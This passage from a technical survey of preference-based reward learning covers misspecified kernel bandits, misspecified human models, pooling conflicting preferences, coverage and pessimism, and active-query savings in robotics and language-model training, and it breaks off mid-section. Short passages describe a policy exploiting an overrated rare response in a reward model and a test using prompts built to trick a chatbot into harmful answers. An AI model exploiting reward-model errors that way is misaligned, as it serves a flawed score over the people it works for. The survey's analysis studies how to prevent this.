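Some of that loss is unavoidable. In the example, the optimistic estimate for style $x$ is $x$ times the optimistic estimate for $w$. As long as the estimate for $w$ is positive, GP-UCB chooses style 2 and loses 0.5 in every round, even with wider error bars. A learner that ignored the linear model and tried all three styles would find the best one, but trying every option is impossible when there are too many. A simplified version of Bogunovic and Krause's proof uses a reward that is 0 everywhere on a continuous range, except at one unknown point where it is $\epsilon$. The zero function matches this reward to within $\epsilon$. Any algorithm will almost certainly miss the special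 point, observe only zeros and lose $\epsilon$ in every round.

EC-GP-UCB requires $\epsilon$ as an input, but a designer rarely knows it. Without $\epsilon$, the usual proof fails because the learner may rarely query the best option, so its uncertainty about that option may not shrink. A second algorithm, Phased GP Uncertainty Sampling, has the same bound up to logarithmic factors and doesn't require $\epsilon$. Like MR-LPF, it works in rounds of growing length, querying the most uncertain options and then eliminating any options that look bad. Its error bars ignore $\epsilon$, so it may eliminate the best option. But one nearly as good survives each round, and the number of rounds grows only logarithmically. This partly answers the worry that a wrong kernel could ruin an elimination method, although the proof covers scores, not comparisons.

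Elimination also requires a fixed list of options. When the options change from round to round, as they do in traffic, Bogunovic and Krause run several copies of EC-GP-UCB with different guesses for $\epsilon$. They drop a copy once its rewards fall so far behind the others' that its regret bound can't hold.

The factor $\sqrt{\Gamma(T)}$ in the second term becomes large when there are many features. For a Matérn kernel with $\nu=2.5$ and ten features, it is about 22 after 10,000 rounds. An $\epsilon$ of 0.05 would then allow an average loss of about 1.1 per round, ignoring constants. Maran and Szepesvári (2026), in *Sharper Guarantees for Misspecified Kernelized Bandit Optimization*, remove the factor. Up to logarithms, their bound is of order

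$$\sqrt{\Gamma(T)\,T}+\epsilon\,T$$

so misspecification costs only about 0.05 per round in the same example.

The factor comes from fitting one model to the whole space. Each prediction is a weighted sum of all the scores, so small errors in many places can add up. Maran and Szepesvári use a version of π-GP-UCB, which fits separate models to small regions. With two features and $\nu=2.5$, the algorithm splits a square of side 1/4 into four once the square contains 1,024 scores, and fits a new model to each part. The proof requires the kernel's eigenvalues to shrink fast enough as a region gets smaller, and its eigenfunctions to stay bounded. Matérn kernels meet both conditions, and for them the first term of the bound grows at the best possible rate, unlike the earlier bound for π-GP-UCB.

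The extra factor can't be removed for kernels in general. A linear model with $d$ features is also a kernel model, and misspecifying it can add $\epsilon\sqrt d$ to the regret per round under any algorithm. The sharper bound also requires the designer to know $\epsilon$.

Maran and Szepesvári also study queries drawn at random from a fixed distribution. In this case, $\epsilon$ is multiplied by the Lebesgue constant, the largest factor by which the fit can magnify a uniform error. This constant depends on the kernel and the query distribution. For a periodic kernel on one feature whose eigenvalues decrease steadily, it grows only logarithmically as the ridge penalty shrinks. For a product of $m$ such kernels, the proven bound grows as the logarithm to the power $2m-1$. With two features and a penalty of 0.001, this is about 330, ignoring constants, while a more general bound in the same paper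 gives at most about 32. The improvement is clear for one feature, but with two it may appear only at very small penalties.

### People who act differently from the model

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) studies how accurate a model of a person has to be when the learner watches demonstrations instead of asking for comparisons. A person with reward parameters $\theta^*$ chooses actions with probabilities $\pi^*(a\mid\theta^*)$. The learner assumes a different formula, $\tilde\pi(a\mid\theta)$, and finds the parameters $\tilde\theta$ that make the recorded actions most probable. The error in the human model is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of probabilities, and the error in the reward is $\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|^2$.

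Their first theorem shows that the learner can get a person's reward badly wrong even when its assumed model is close to that person's behaviour in every situation. For any model, any set of demonstrations with continuous actions and any tolerance, however small, there is a possible person who stays within that tolerance but for whom the learner's squared error exceeds half the largest squared distance between any two allowed parameters. The error is therefore unbounded if the parameters are.

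For example, let a person choose a number $a$ between 0 and 1, with reward $a^\theta(1-a)^{1-\theta}$. A $\theta$ near 1 favours high numbers and a $\theta$ near 0 favours low ones. The learner sees one choice, $a=0.999$, and infers that $\theta$ is close to 1. But suppose that people with $\theta$ below 0.001 have an odd habit. They are about a billion times as likely as the model predicts to pick a number from an interval of width $10^{-12}$ around 0.999. A learner that knew about the habit would infer a $\theta$ near 0. Yet these people land in the interval only about six times in 10,000 choices, and the divergence from the model is about 0.01. (Hong and colleagues place the choice at exactly 1, where the reward is 0 for every $\theta$ below 1, so the inference to $\theta\approx1$ doesn't follow.)

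Hong and colleagues consider this case unlikely in practice because the habit has to coincide with the one action that the learner happened to record, and even people with the habit rarely take that action. The theorem requires every recorded action to be the person's most likely one, but with continuous actions, the peak of a probability density can be so narrow that almost no choices fall within it.

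Their second theorem adds the assumption that the log-probability of every action is strongly concave in $\theta$, with curvature at least $c$. The expected error in the reward is then at most linear in the error of the human model:

$$\mathbb{E}\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|^2\le\frac2c\,\mathbb{E}_s\Bigl[\mathrm{KL}\bigl(\pi^*(\cdot\mid s,\theta^*)\,\|\,\tilde\pi(\cdot\mid s,\theta^*)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

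where $s$ runs over the situations the person encounters. Because the left side is a squared error, halving the bound on the distance itself takes a human model with a quarter of the divergence. The assumption rules out actions that become less attractive as $\theta$ rises and then more attractive again. This can happen even in simple tasks. Hong and colleagues describe a small grid in which moving up is best when $\theta$ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

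The published proof contains a slip: one step treats the demonstrations as if the person had acted on the inferred reward. With unlimited data, a shorter argument gives the same bound. Write $p$ for the person's true action probabilities in a single situation. Since $\tilde\theta$ maximises the average log-likelihood, and this average has curvature at least $c$,

$$\frac c2\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|^2\le\mathbb{E}_p\!\left[\log\frac{\tilde\pi(a\mid\tilde\theta)}{\tilde\pi(a\mid\theta^*)}\right]=\mathrm{KL}\bigl(p\,\|\,\tilde\pi(\theta^*)\bigr)-\mathrm{KL}\bigl(p\,\|\,\tilde\pi(\tilde\theta)\bigr)$$

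The last divergence cannot be negative, so dropping it gives the bound. Averaging over situations extends the argument to longer tasks. A finite sample adds ordinary estimation error.

Hong and colleagues also bound the divergence for two common biases, misjudging the effects of one's actions and undervaluing the future. Both bounds are linear in the size of the bias, but the constants are very large. For their grid experiments, which have five actions, rewards of up to 3 and a discount factor of 0.98, the constant for misjudged effects is 75,000, although the unknown parameter lies between 1 and 4.

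In simulation, the biases caused much smaller errors in the inferred reward. In three grid worlds, a simulated demonstrator could cross dangerous ground to a goal worth 3 or stop at a nearer waypoint worth 1, and each move had a 30 percent chance of going in the wrong direction. Hong and colleagues made the demonstrator underestimate that chance or undervalue future rewards. In Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, the learner inferred the position of the landing pad from demonstrators who misjudged their engines or were still learning to play. Across these tests, the error grew at most linearly with the divergence.

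For human data, they recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander and trained a policy to imitate all of them. The players tended not to allow for gravity and crashed before reaching a pad that was off to one side. As the assumed model moved step by step from near-perfect play towards this imitation, the error in the reward fell. The evidence is encouraging but narrow, because each experiment had a single unknown parameter and an imitation of ten people pooled together may hide individual quirks.

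The shorter proof also works for comparisons if $p$ stands for the true answer probabilities. The curvature $c$ then depends on the queries. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, $c$ is at least the smallest eigenvalue of the design matrix $A(\lambda)$ divided by the inverse slope $\kappa$. Queries that barely test some direction in feature space, or that pair very good options with very bad ones, therefore weaken the guarantee against errors in the model of the person.

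Suppose, for instance, that people answer at random 10 percent of the time, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, but the designer's model leaves this out. The driver's true weights are again 1 for speed and 2 for distance. The designer estimates the speed weight from a pair of drives that differ by one unit of speed, and the distance weight from a pair that differ by three units of distance. Random answers hardly affect the speed comparison, which gives a weight of 0.89. In the distance comparison, people choose the better drive 94.8 percent of the time instead of 99.8 percent, which gives a weight of only 0.97. The learner will then give up one unit of distance for 1.5 units of speed, which lowers the driver's true reward by 0.5. If the distance pair had differed by only half a unit, both weights would have shrunk by the same factor and the learner would have refused the trade.

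### Pooling people with different aims

Even if every person answers consistently, their combined answers may not follow the assumed model. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives the example of a chatbot that advises school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are US aid for low-income students. Suppose 20 percent of users gain 10 from this information and 80 percent lose 1. The information is worth 1.2 on average, but it loses 80 percent of its comparisons with other content, so the reward model ranks it below that content.

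No method can reliably correct this from anonymous comparisons. If the 20 percent gained only 2, the information would lower users' reward by 0.4 on average, but people would give the same answers. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, in general, even unlimited comparisons aren't enough to identify the option with the highest average reward. Scores would be enough, because least-squares regression on them converges to the average. But scores help only if people use the same scale and report honestly, and averaging them gives a lot of weight to people with the most extreme preferences.

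What the Bradley–Terry fit produces instead is a ranking by Borda score. If people compare every pair equally often, the best fit $\hat u$ satisfies, apart from a small regularisation term,

$$\sum_b\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\hat u(a)-\hat u(b))}}=\sum_b P(a\succ b)$$

for every option $a$. The left side is the number of wins the model predicts for $a$ against all the options, and the right side is the number it actually gets on average. Since the left side rises with $\hat u(a)$, the option with the highest average win rate gets the highest reward. This ranking agrees with the average reward if people's differences act like independent noise with the same distribution for every option. It need not agree otherwise, even when the majority prefers the option with the higher average reward in every pair.

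In the earlier example, A was the Condorcet winner but B had the higher Borda score. This happens if 51 percent of people rank the options A, B, C and the other 49 percent rank them B, C, A. If all pairs are compared equally often, the reward model ranks B first. If the designer asks only about pairs that include A, the model ranks A first, even though people's preferences are the same.

The 51 percent could also lie to get A chosen. If they claim to prefer C to B, then B's average win rate drops to 49 percent, C's is 50 percent, and A comes first with 51 percent. Voting theorists have long known that voters can gain from this kind of misreporting under the Borda rule. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that people whose feedback trains a reward model have the same incentive.

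Their remedy is to estimate a distribution of rewards for each option instead of a single number. In one version, each option has its own mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and the probability of preferring $a$ to $b$ is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a-\mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2}}\right)$$

These standard deviations describe disagreement, not a lack of data, so unlike the error bars of a Gaussian process, they don't shrink to zero as answers accumulate.

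Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on comparisons of chatbot responses, half of them judged for helpfulness and half for harmlessness, without labelling which was which in the reward model's training data. The text explained 89 percent of the variation in reward for the helpfulness data alone, 77 percent for the harmlessness data alone and 53 percent for the mixture, so the method detected the conflict between the two aims. They also tried prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixture scored the harmful answer higher for 25 percent of these prompts. Ranking responses by a very low quantile of the estimated reward distribution cut this to 13 percent in the better of two versions, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68 to 66 percent. The designer still has to decide how much caution the conflict justifies.

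### Behaviour that the data do not cover

A reward model can be accurate on average and still lead to a bad policy. Suppose every response to a prompt has a true reward of 1, except one that has a true reward of 0 and makes up 0.01 percent of the data. The reward model scores the others correctly but gives this one a 2. Its mean squared error is only 0.0004, yet a policy that maximises the modelled reward always produces the rare response and gets a true reward of 0 instead of 1, the largest possible loss in this example.

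A limit on the largest error would prevent this. If the reward model is wrong by at most $\epsilon$ for every response, the response with the highest predicted reward is at most $2\epsilon$ worse than the best. A limit on how far the policy moves from the data would also prevent it. If the policy may produce each response at most $C$ times as often as it appears in the data, the reward model's average absolute error on the policy's responses is at most $C$ times its average on the data.

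*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) shows that the problem can arise even when the reward model has the right form and people follow the Bradley–Terry model. Its example has four options and two unknown parameters that matter, with true values $\theta_1=-1$ and $\theta_2=0.1$.

| Option | Reward in the model | True reward |
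|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | $\theta_1+\theta_2$ | −0.9 |
| $a_2$ | $\theta_1$ | −1 |
| $a_3$ | 0 | 0 |
| $a_4$ | $\theta_2$ | 0.1 |

People compare $a_1$ with $a_2$ many times, which reveals $\theta_2$, but compare $a_2$ with $a_3$ only once. With probability 27 percent, $a_2$ wins that single comparison. Maximum likelihood then gives $\theta_1$ a positive value, so the learner picks $a_1$ or $a_2$ and loses at least 1. The expected loss therefore stays at about 0.27 or more, however often people repeat the first comparison. Zhu and colleagues prove a lower bound of 0.1. The maximum likelihood estimate still converges if one weights each error by how often the queries tested it, since a mistake about $\theta_1$ then has a weight of only $1/n$.

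The pessimistic method keeps a set $\Theta$ of all parameters that fit the answers reasonably well, and picks the option with the best worst case:

$$\hat a=\arg\max_a\;\min_{\theta\in\Theta}\;\theta^\top\bigl(\phi(a)-v\bigr)$$

Here $\phi(a)$ is the feature vector of option $a$, and $v$ is the feature vector of a reference option. The formula needs a reference because comparisons determine only differences in reward. With $a_3$ as the reference, the worst case for $a_1$ and $a_2$ is very low, since $\theta_1$ could be very negative, while the worst case for $a_4$ approaches 0.1. Given enough answers, the learner picks $a_4$, and Zhu and colleagues prove that the learner's loss shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$.

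This success depends heavily on the reference. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the option that appears most often in the data, which in their own example is $a_2$. Measured against $a_2$, the advantage of $a_1$ is $\theta_2$, which is well known, while the advantage of $a_4$ is $\theta_2-\theta_1$, which is not. The pessimistic learner would then choose $a_1$ and lose 1 almost every time, whereas maximum likelihood fails only 27 percent of the time. The theorem allows for this, because its bound is proportional to a coverage factor:

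$$\Lambda=\bigl\|\Sigma^{-1/2}\bigl(\phi(a^*)-v\bigr)\bigr\|$$

where $\Sigma$ is the average of $zz^\top$ over the queried feature differences $z$ and $a^*$ is the best option. With $a_3$ as the reference, $\Lambda$ stays close to 1. With $a_2$ it grows like $\sqrt n$ and cancels the benefit of more answers. Pessimism guarantees only that the learner does about as well as the options whose advantage over the reference the data establish.

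GP-UCB and its relatives instead favour uncertain options, which makes sense while queries continue because the next answer will expose an option that the learner has overrated. After the last query, no further answer can correct that mistake, so pessimism is safer. Bhatia and colleagues' passive plan needs neither optimism nor pessimism, because it covers all the directions that matter before the learner picks a policy.

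For neural reward models, the exact set $\Theta$ is impractical to compute. Zhu and colleagues see the usual penalty for moving away from the reference policy as a substitute, since it keeps a language model close to responses that the data cover. How much it helps depends on its size $\eta$. The policy that maximises modelled reward minus the penalty produces each response with probability proportional to

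$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,e^{\hat r(a)/\eta}$$

Suppose the reference policy produces the overrated response from the earlier example 0.01 percent of the time. The trained policy then produces it 1.5 percent of the time with $\eta=0.2$ and almost always with $\eta=0.05$.

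## Query savings in simulated control and robotics

The proofs show how quickly losses shrink as answers accumulate, but their constants are too loose to predict how many answers a particular robot will need. In experiments, the number has ranged from about ten comparisons for a small simulated maze to 5,500 for a video game. In most of these experiments, a program supplies the answers, and the usual baseline is a learner that picks its queries at random.

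### A better reward model or better questions

Bıyık and colleagues tested their Gaussian process reward model in two simulations. In one, another car cuts in front of the learner's car, and in the other, a robot hits a falling capsule towards baskets. A program answered up to 200 comparisons according to the probit model, using a random reward function that was either linear or quadratic in the features. When the reward was quadratic, the Gaussian process predicted new answers better than a linear model did. The linear model's accuracy also varied widely from run to run. When the reward was linear, the linear model learned faster, but the Gaussian process eventually matched it.

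Choosing queries by information gain also beat choosing them at random, though the size of the advantage depends on the test set. The clips came from random actions, so most showed a car edging back and forth or a robot missing the capsule. Bıyık and colleagues tested only on clips that differed clearly from each other, which gave rare behaviour as much weight as common behaviour. They point out that random queries can look as good or better with a much larger test set, because uneventful clips then dominate both the queries and the test. Testing on distinct clips seems right for reward learning, since optimising a policy tends to produce behaviour that is rare in random data.

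Ten people then taught a real robot arm to play a kind of mini-golf. The robot controlled only the speed and angle of its shot and had no information about where the eight targets were. Each person privately scored the targets from 2 to 9, then answered 15 comparisons for each of three methods and five random comparisons for testing. At the end, the robot played the best shot according to each reward model, and the person rated each shot from 1 to 9.

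| Reward model and queries | Test answers predicted correctly | Average rating of the final shot |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, information gain | 74% | 6.9 |
| Gaussian process, random | 62% | 5.1 |
| Linear, information gain | 62% | 3.4 |

The top row is significantly better than the other two on both measures. Each method's accuracy was measured on only 50 test answers, so 74 and 62 percent mean 37 and 31 correct predictions. The choice of reward model affected the ratings about twice as much as the choice of queries. A linear reward is always highest at the edge of the robot's range, so the linear model could not represent a target in the middle, whatever questions were asked.

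### Uncertainty estimates for neural networks

For neural reward models, the benefit of active querying depends heavily on how the learner estimates its uncertainty. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, September 2026) compared five ways of estimating uncertainty on 12 simulated tasks, including walking robots, a hand twirling a pen and a ball in a maze. The paper's own method uses an extended Kalman filter, an algorithm from robotics and signal processing that keeps a Gaussian estimate of an unknown state and corrects it after each measurement. Here the state is the network's weights, which the filter can change only along 200 directions taken from a short warm-up training run. The filter uses each answer once, while the other four methods reuse all earlier answers.

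Every method received eight warm-up comparisons and then 60 more from a pool of 150,000. A program answered them according to the Bradley–Terry model, picking the worse behaviour 5 to 15 percent of the time. Throughout learning, Zhou and Biyik measured the probability each reward model gave to a separate set of answers. The table gives the normalised area under the learning curve for queries chosen by information gain, minus the area for queries chosen at random.

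| Uncertainty estimate | Advantage over random queries | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of five networks | 0.12 | below 0.001 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.04 | 0.011 |
| Random sampling of the last layer's weights | 0.03 | below 0.001 |
| Extended Kalman filter | 0.01 | 0.077 |
| Dropout (switching off random parts of one network) | −0.02 | 0.825 |

Zhou and Biyik write elsewhere in the paper that active querying improved all five methods, but their tests don't support this for dropout or for their own filter. The Laplace result would also narrowly miss the usual 5 percent threshold after a Bonferroni correction for five tests.

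The ensemble gained the most from active querying, but the filter with random queries still beat the ensemble with active ones. When both used active queries, the filter led by 0.05, and only 0.01 of that lead came from its active querying. Zhou and Biyik suspect that methods like the ensemble overfit to the eight warm-up answers. Part of the ensemble's large gain may therefore come from active queries correcting a poor initial fit.

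Active querying helped the filter and last-layer sampling when Zhou and Biyik selected queries by information gain, but not when they used disagreement or the entropy of the predicted answer. The filter's clearest benefit is speed. Last-layer sampling learned about as well, but with active queries it took 13 hours, compared with 12 minutes for the filter.

### Questions tied to the policy

A reward model can predict answers to queries well without leading to a better policy, so Lindner and colleagues judged Information Directed Reward Learning (IDRL) by the regret of the final policy. A program answered all the queries. In grid mazes with randomly placed objects, IDRL found better policies with a limited number of queries than did random selection or rules that reduce uncertainty about the whole reward function.

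The largest savings came in a task where a simulated robot must move along a corridor and stop at a goal. The program rated short clips of movement, and each method could use up to 20 ratings.

| Method | Regret, swimming robot | Regret, four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|
| Random queries | 11.8 | 15 |
| Information gain about the whole reward function | 13.3 | 17.2 |
| Expected improvement on the best clip so far | 12.0 | 17.5 |
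| IDRL, new candidate policies after every query | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| IDRL, candidate policies computed only once | 7.6 | 12 |

IDRL first queried clips near the robot's starting position, then moved along the corridor as the policy improved. The other methods' queries were spread over the whole corridor. IDRL's reward model was accurate where it mattered for the policy, though not necessarily more accurate overall. Training new candidate policies after every query raised the running time to about 40 hours, compared with two or three for the other methods. Training them only once cut the time to 20 hours for the swimming robot and 10 for the four-legged one, but removed much of IDRL's advantage.

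IDRL's advantage was smaller in a driving simulation, where it did only slightly better than choosing queries by information gain about the reward. Lindner and colleagues first computed the best policy for each of 200 random reward functions, then asked for comparisons between those policies. Every query already compared two sensible ways of driving, so there were fewer bad queries for a selection rule to avoid.

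Lindner and colleagues also tested a version of IDRL for deep networks on eight standard robot tasks, with 1,400 comparisons each. On average, it learned good policies faster than random querying or information gain. It was clearly better on some tasks, but worse than random querying on a few, such as HalfCheetah, in which a two-legged simulated robot has to run fast. Some of the average gain came from showing clips of the candidate policies as well as the current one. Without those extra clips, performance fell on most tasks but rose on one. So performance here depends on which policies supply the clips as well as on the rule for pairing them.

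### When random queries do as well

Christiano and colleagues' disagreement rule did worse than random pairs of clips on some tasks. In that test, a program labeled 700 comparisons for each robot task and 5,500 for each video game. Christiano and colleagues called their rule a crude approximation and said that a system should ideally choose queries by the expected value of the information.

Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, compared random and active queries on recorded data. The learner takes its clips from the recordings and also trains its policy on them, so nobody has to run an untested policy on a robot. A program answered each comparison by choosing the clip with the higher true reward. The number of comparisons ranged from about ten in the smaller maze to about 200 for HalfCheetah. In the table, a random policy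 scores 0 and a policy trained on the true reward scores 100.

| Task | Random queries | Ensemble, disagreement | Ensemble, information gain | Dropout, disagreement | Dropout, information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 78 | 94 | 89 | 88 | 61 |
| Medium maze | 72 | 86 | 71 | 53 | 44 |
| HalfCheetah | 96 | 114 | 101 | 84 | 92 |
| Merging traffic | 110 | 89 | 92 | 86 | 84 |
| Robot in a kitchen | 80 | 105 | 159 | 49 | 65 |

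Choosing queries by ensemble disagreement beat random querying on four of the five tasks. Random querying did best on merging traffic, although Shin and colleagues say in their discussion that ensemble disagreement won on all five. With dropout, active querying did worse than random querying in nine of the ten cases, which agrees with Zhou and Biyik's later result. Choosing queries using poor uncertainty estimates can evidently be worse than choosing them at random.

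Each number is an average over only three runs. Several scores exceed 100, which means the learned reward led to a better policy than the true reward did. This can happen if the true reward is hard to optimise from the recordings and the learned one gives the policy more guidance. So a higher score in this table doesn't always indicate a more accurate reward model.

### Tasks that hardly need a reward

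Shin and colleagues also checked whether standard benchmarks need reward learning. They took 17 tasks with recorded data and replaced every reward with zero or with the average reward in the recordings. By their measure, performance dropped by less than 20 percent on 12 of the tasks. On one version of Hopper, in which a one-legged robot must hop forward, a policy trained on the true reward scored 1,152 and one trained on the constant average scored 1,193.

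A learner with a constant reward imitates the recordings, which works well if a competent policy produced them. Even a badly fitted reward model can then lead to good behaviour, so comparing query rules on such a task measures very little. Shin and colleagues therefore ran their main comparison on the five tasks where performance dropped by 20 percent or more.

This complicates the last part of Zhou and Biyik's experiment. Policies trained on the reward models from all five methods performed about equally well, although the reward models differed clearly in how well they predicted answers. Many of the tasks came from the same collection of benchmarks. They weren't all trivial, since a policy trained on zero reward usually did worse than one trained on the true reward. But a task only moderately sensitive to the reward may still hide real differences between reward models.

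Constant rewards can also work when the learner interacts with its environment. Shin and colleagues cite a finding by Freire and colleagues (2020) that a reward of +1 or −1 at every step is often enough to match a trained policy on standard tasks. For example, if an episode ends when the robot falls over, +1 per step teaches it to stay upright. Freire and colleagues built small diagnostic tasks that each test a single ability, and found that common reward learning and imitation algorithms are highly sensitive to implementation details. A small difference between two query rules in one implementation may therefore disappear in another.

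Shin and colleagues designed tasks that the recordings never show in full, so that success would depend on the reward. One set of recordings contained only trips between random points in an open maze. One of the researchers compared clips of these trips, and the resulting policy circled the maze counter-clockwise, which no recording showed. In another test, the recordings came from random control of a cart with a pole hinged to it. The pole stood upright for an average of 23 of 200 steps in the recordings, but for 111 under the policy trained on a learned reward.

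A review of research on physical controllers also found no standard set of benchmark problems for control. The review, *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026), covered 110 studies that tuned real hardware with Bayesian optimisation, the family of methods that includes GP-UCB. Without shared benchmarks, query counts from different papers are hard to compare, even for similar robots.

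### Tuning dozens of parameters

Gaussian process methods usually handle only a few features, and the bound for MR-LPF suggests why. With $\nu=2.5$ and 33 features, it implies that making $\epsilon$ ten times smaller takes more than $10^{15}$ times as many comparisons. Because searching the whole space is infeasible in the worst case, Menn, Kober and colleagues, in *Local Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (June 2026), search only near the best setting found so far, with no assurance of finding the best setting overall.

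Their most reliable method, TuRPBO, keeps a box around the current best setting and chooses new settings only inside it. It enlarges the box after several wins in a row and shrinks the box after several losses. Another method, PrefSQP, estimates the slope and curvature of the reward around the current setting and uses them to choose which way to move.

A program compared noisy values of artificial reward functions with 8 to 96 parameters. Local search and the baselines, which search the whole space, each had ten comparisons per parameter, or 960 for the largest problem. Local search did better when there were many parameters and the reward changed quickly between nearby settings. On smooth rewards, the global methods did as well or better, and local search sometimes got stuck near a poor starting point.

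Menn and colleagues also tuned control policies for two simulated robots, Hopper and a two-legged walker. The policies had 33 parameters for Hopper and 102 for the walker. They first tried 165 random policies for Hopper and 510 for the walker, then started from the best one for each robot and made another 330 comparisons for Hopper and 1,020 for the walker. TuRPBO found the best final policy for both robots. One global method's final policy was close in performance, so its excess risk was almost as low, but it tried many more bad policies along the way, which made its cumulative regret much higher.

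The purely local methods, which skip the initial random search, were less reliable, so they suit a designer who already has a controller that works reasonably well. Menn and colleagues acknowledge that artificial rewards don't capture how inconsistent people can be, or that people often can't tell two similar settings apart.

### Questions that people can answer

Bıyık, Losey and colleagues compared volume removal with information gain, and the main issue was whether people can tell the options apart. In simulations with 100 repetitions on each of four tasks, information gain learned faster on all of them. The simulated answerer also made fewer mistakes on information gain's questions, especially the early ones. Adding an "about equal" option helped volume removal a great deal, because it prevents the useless comparison of a drive with itself from being the optimal query, but information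 gain remained ahead.

They then tested the rules on people, with 15 participants for two simulated tasks and 12 for a real robot arm. Each participant answered 15 questions from each rule in random order, without knowing which rule had chosen each question. Participants rated the information gain questions as significantly easier on all three tasks. On the two simulated tasks, they also reported significantly fewer information gain pairs that they couldn't tell apart. After each simulated task, they saw the best behaviour under each learned reward function and significantly preferred the behaviour from information gain.

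Giving a learner demonstrations can save more questions than improving its selection rule. In simulations, a learner that had seen one demonstration and asked ten questions did as well as a learner without a demonstration that had asked 30 questions for driving, 35 for landing a spacecraft and 20 for reaching with a robot arm. On the robot arm task, however, the learner did worse with three demonstrations than with one, because good demonstrations were hard to produce.

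In another study, 15 people trained the real arm with five demonstrations and also with one demonstration plus 15 comparisons. They thought the arm did the task better with the second method, which they also preferred. But they didn't find that method significantly easier, and several complained about waiting roughly 45 seconds for the program to prepare each question. A count of queries leaves out this waiting time, which comes to more than 11 minutes for 15 questions.

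The same holds for comparisons that take physical effort. In *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization*, Tucker and colleagues (2020) had people walk in a motorised exoskeleton, say which of two gaits they preferred and, if they wished, suggest improvements. The algorithm consistently found gaits they liked, but the trials demonstrated a prototype on a few people and didn't measure how many comparisons active querying saved.

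The form of the question also affects how much people can convey in a given time. In *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (written in 2022, published in October 2026), Ou, Mayer and colleagues tested six ways of asking for feedback with 360 people. Participants helped a program adjust either four settings of a text summariser or five colour settings of a photo editor. Some rated one result at a time or chose between two, while others rated or ranked several at once. After four initial rounds, Bayesian optimisation proposed new results until the participant was satisfied or reached 20 rounds.

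Rating a single photo took people longer than choosing between two. For text summaries, the times did not differ significantly. Judging several results at once took longer per round, but no longer per result than choosing between two. If that holds for four results, ranking them would take twice as long as comparing two but could convey up to 4.6 bits instead of one. Ou and colleagues recommend having people rank several results and show how far apart the results are.

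The rating interfaces used a different optimiser from the others, so the study compares optimisers as well as interfaces. Ou and colleagues ran simulations to check that the optimisers were about equally good. The optimiser for comparisons and rankings also discarded ties and "I don't know" answers. Of 635 participants, 360 remained after the researchers excluded, among others, people who answered very quickly, so the results may be too favourable to interfaces that require patience.

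### From programs to people

In most of the simulated tests, the program that answers in place of a person draws its answers from the formula that the learner assumes. Bıyık and colleagues' Gaussian process assumed the probit model, and their program generated answers from exactly that model. Such a test measures how many answers active querying saves when the model of the person is right, but it leaves out the errors people make when they get tired or misread a clip. Simulated tests are easy to repeat, so Bıyık, Losey and colleagues could run 100 repetitions per task.

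A wrong model of the person probably harms active querying more than random querying. Both use the model to interpret answers, but an information gain rule also uses it to predict which questions people can answer reliably. If that prediction is wrong, the rule may keep selecting questions that people find confusing. A simulation can't reveal this problem if the program answering the questions follows the assumed model.

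Studies with people can measure savings in human effort, but they are small. The mini-golf study, with ten participants, could detect that ratings doubled when a Gaussian process replaced the linear model, but it could not have detected a 10 percent reduction in the number of questions. Shin and colleagues also collected answers from people, but did not measure any saving in their effort. Six people each answered 100 random comparisons, and the active rule then chose from those already answered. This reduced the number of answers used for training, but not the number people had to give. In the medium maze, the resulting policy scored 122.6, close to the 134.6 of a policy trained on the true reward.

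Zhou and Biyik tested their five methods on simulated answers and on comparisons collected from a crowd of annotators. On the crowd's comparisons, none of the reward models predicted answers well, and no active version beat its random counterpart. They think this is probably because the annotators had different preferences, which a model of a single person can't represent. But their test replaced a single simulated annotator with many people, so it can't separate the effect of differing preferences from the effect of using human answers. In the mini-golf study, where each reward model learned from one person, active queries did help. That fits Zhou and Biyik's explanation, although the task and the reward model were also much simpler.

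## Query savings in language model training

Preference training of a language model usually starts from a model that has learned to follow instructions by imitating written examples. People or programs then compare pairs of its responses. Published estimates of how many comparisons can be saved by choosing the pairs well vary widely. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, report a more than tenfold saving. Melikidze and colleagues match or beat older methods with a sixth of the labels. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, find no consistent advantage over choosing pairs at random.

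### Prompts as contexts and responses as arms

We can model this kind of training as a bandit problem with an added context. In each round, the learner receives a context, the prompt $x$, and then picks among options, or arms, which are responses $y$ to that prompt. The reward depends on both the prompt and the response, but the learner observes only which of two responses to the same prompt won.

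There are too many possible responses to list, so the learner samples a few and chooses among those. Sixteen responses give 120 pairs, and thirty give 435.

Each prompt usually comes up only once, so the learner can't repeat a comparison to average out the noise. A comparison on one prompt is useful only if it also helps predict preferences on other prompts. How much it helps depends on the kernel in a Gaussian process, and on the network's internal representation of the text in a language model.

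Comparisons are always between responses to the same prompt, so they determine the reward only up to a constant, which can differ between prompts. This doesn't matter, because the policy only has to choose between responses to the same prompt.

### A tenfold saving over offline training

Asghari and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters on up to 200,000 prompts, with one comparison per prompt. They simulated human choices with a reward model based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. The reward model scored both responses, and the winner was drawn at random with probabilities given by the Bradley–Terry model. They measured success by the win rate, which is the average probability, under the same reward model, that the trained model's response beats the starting model's response on 1,000 new prompts.

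The study compared four methods:

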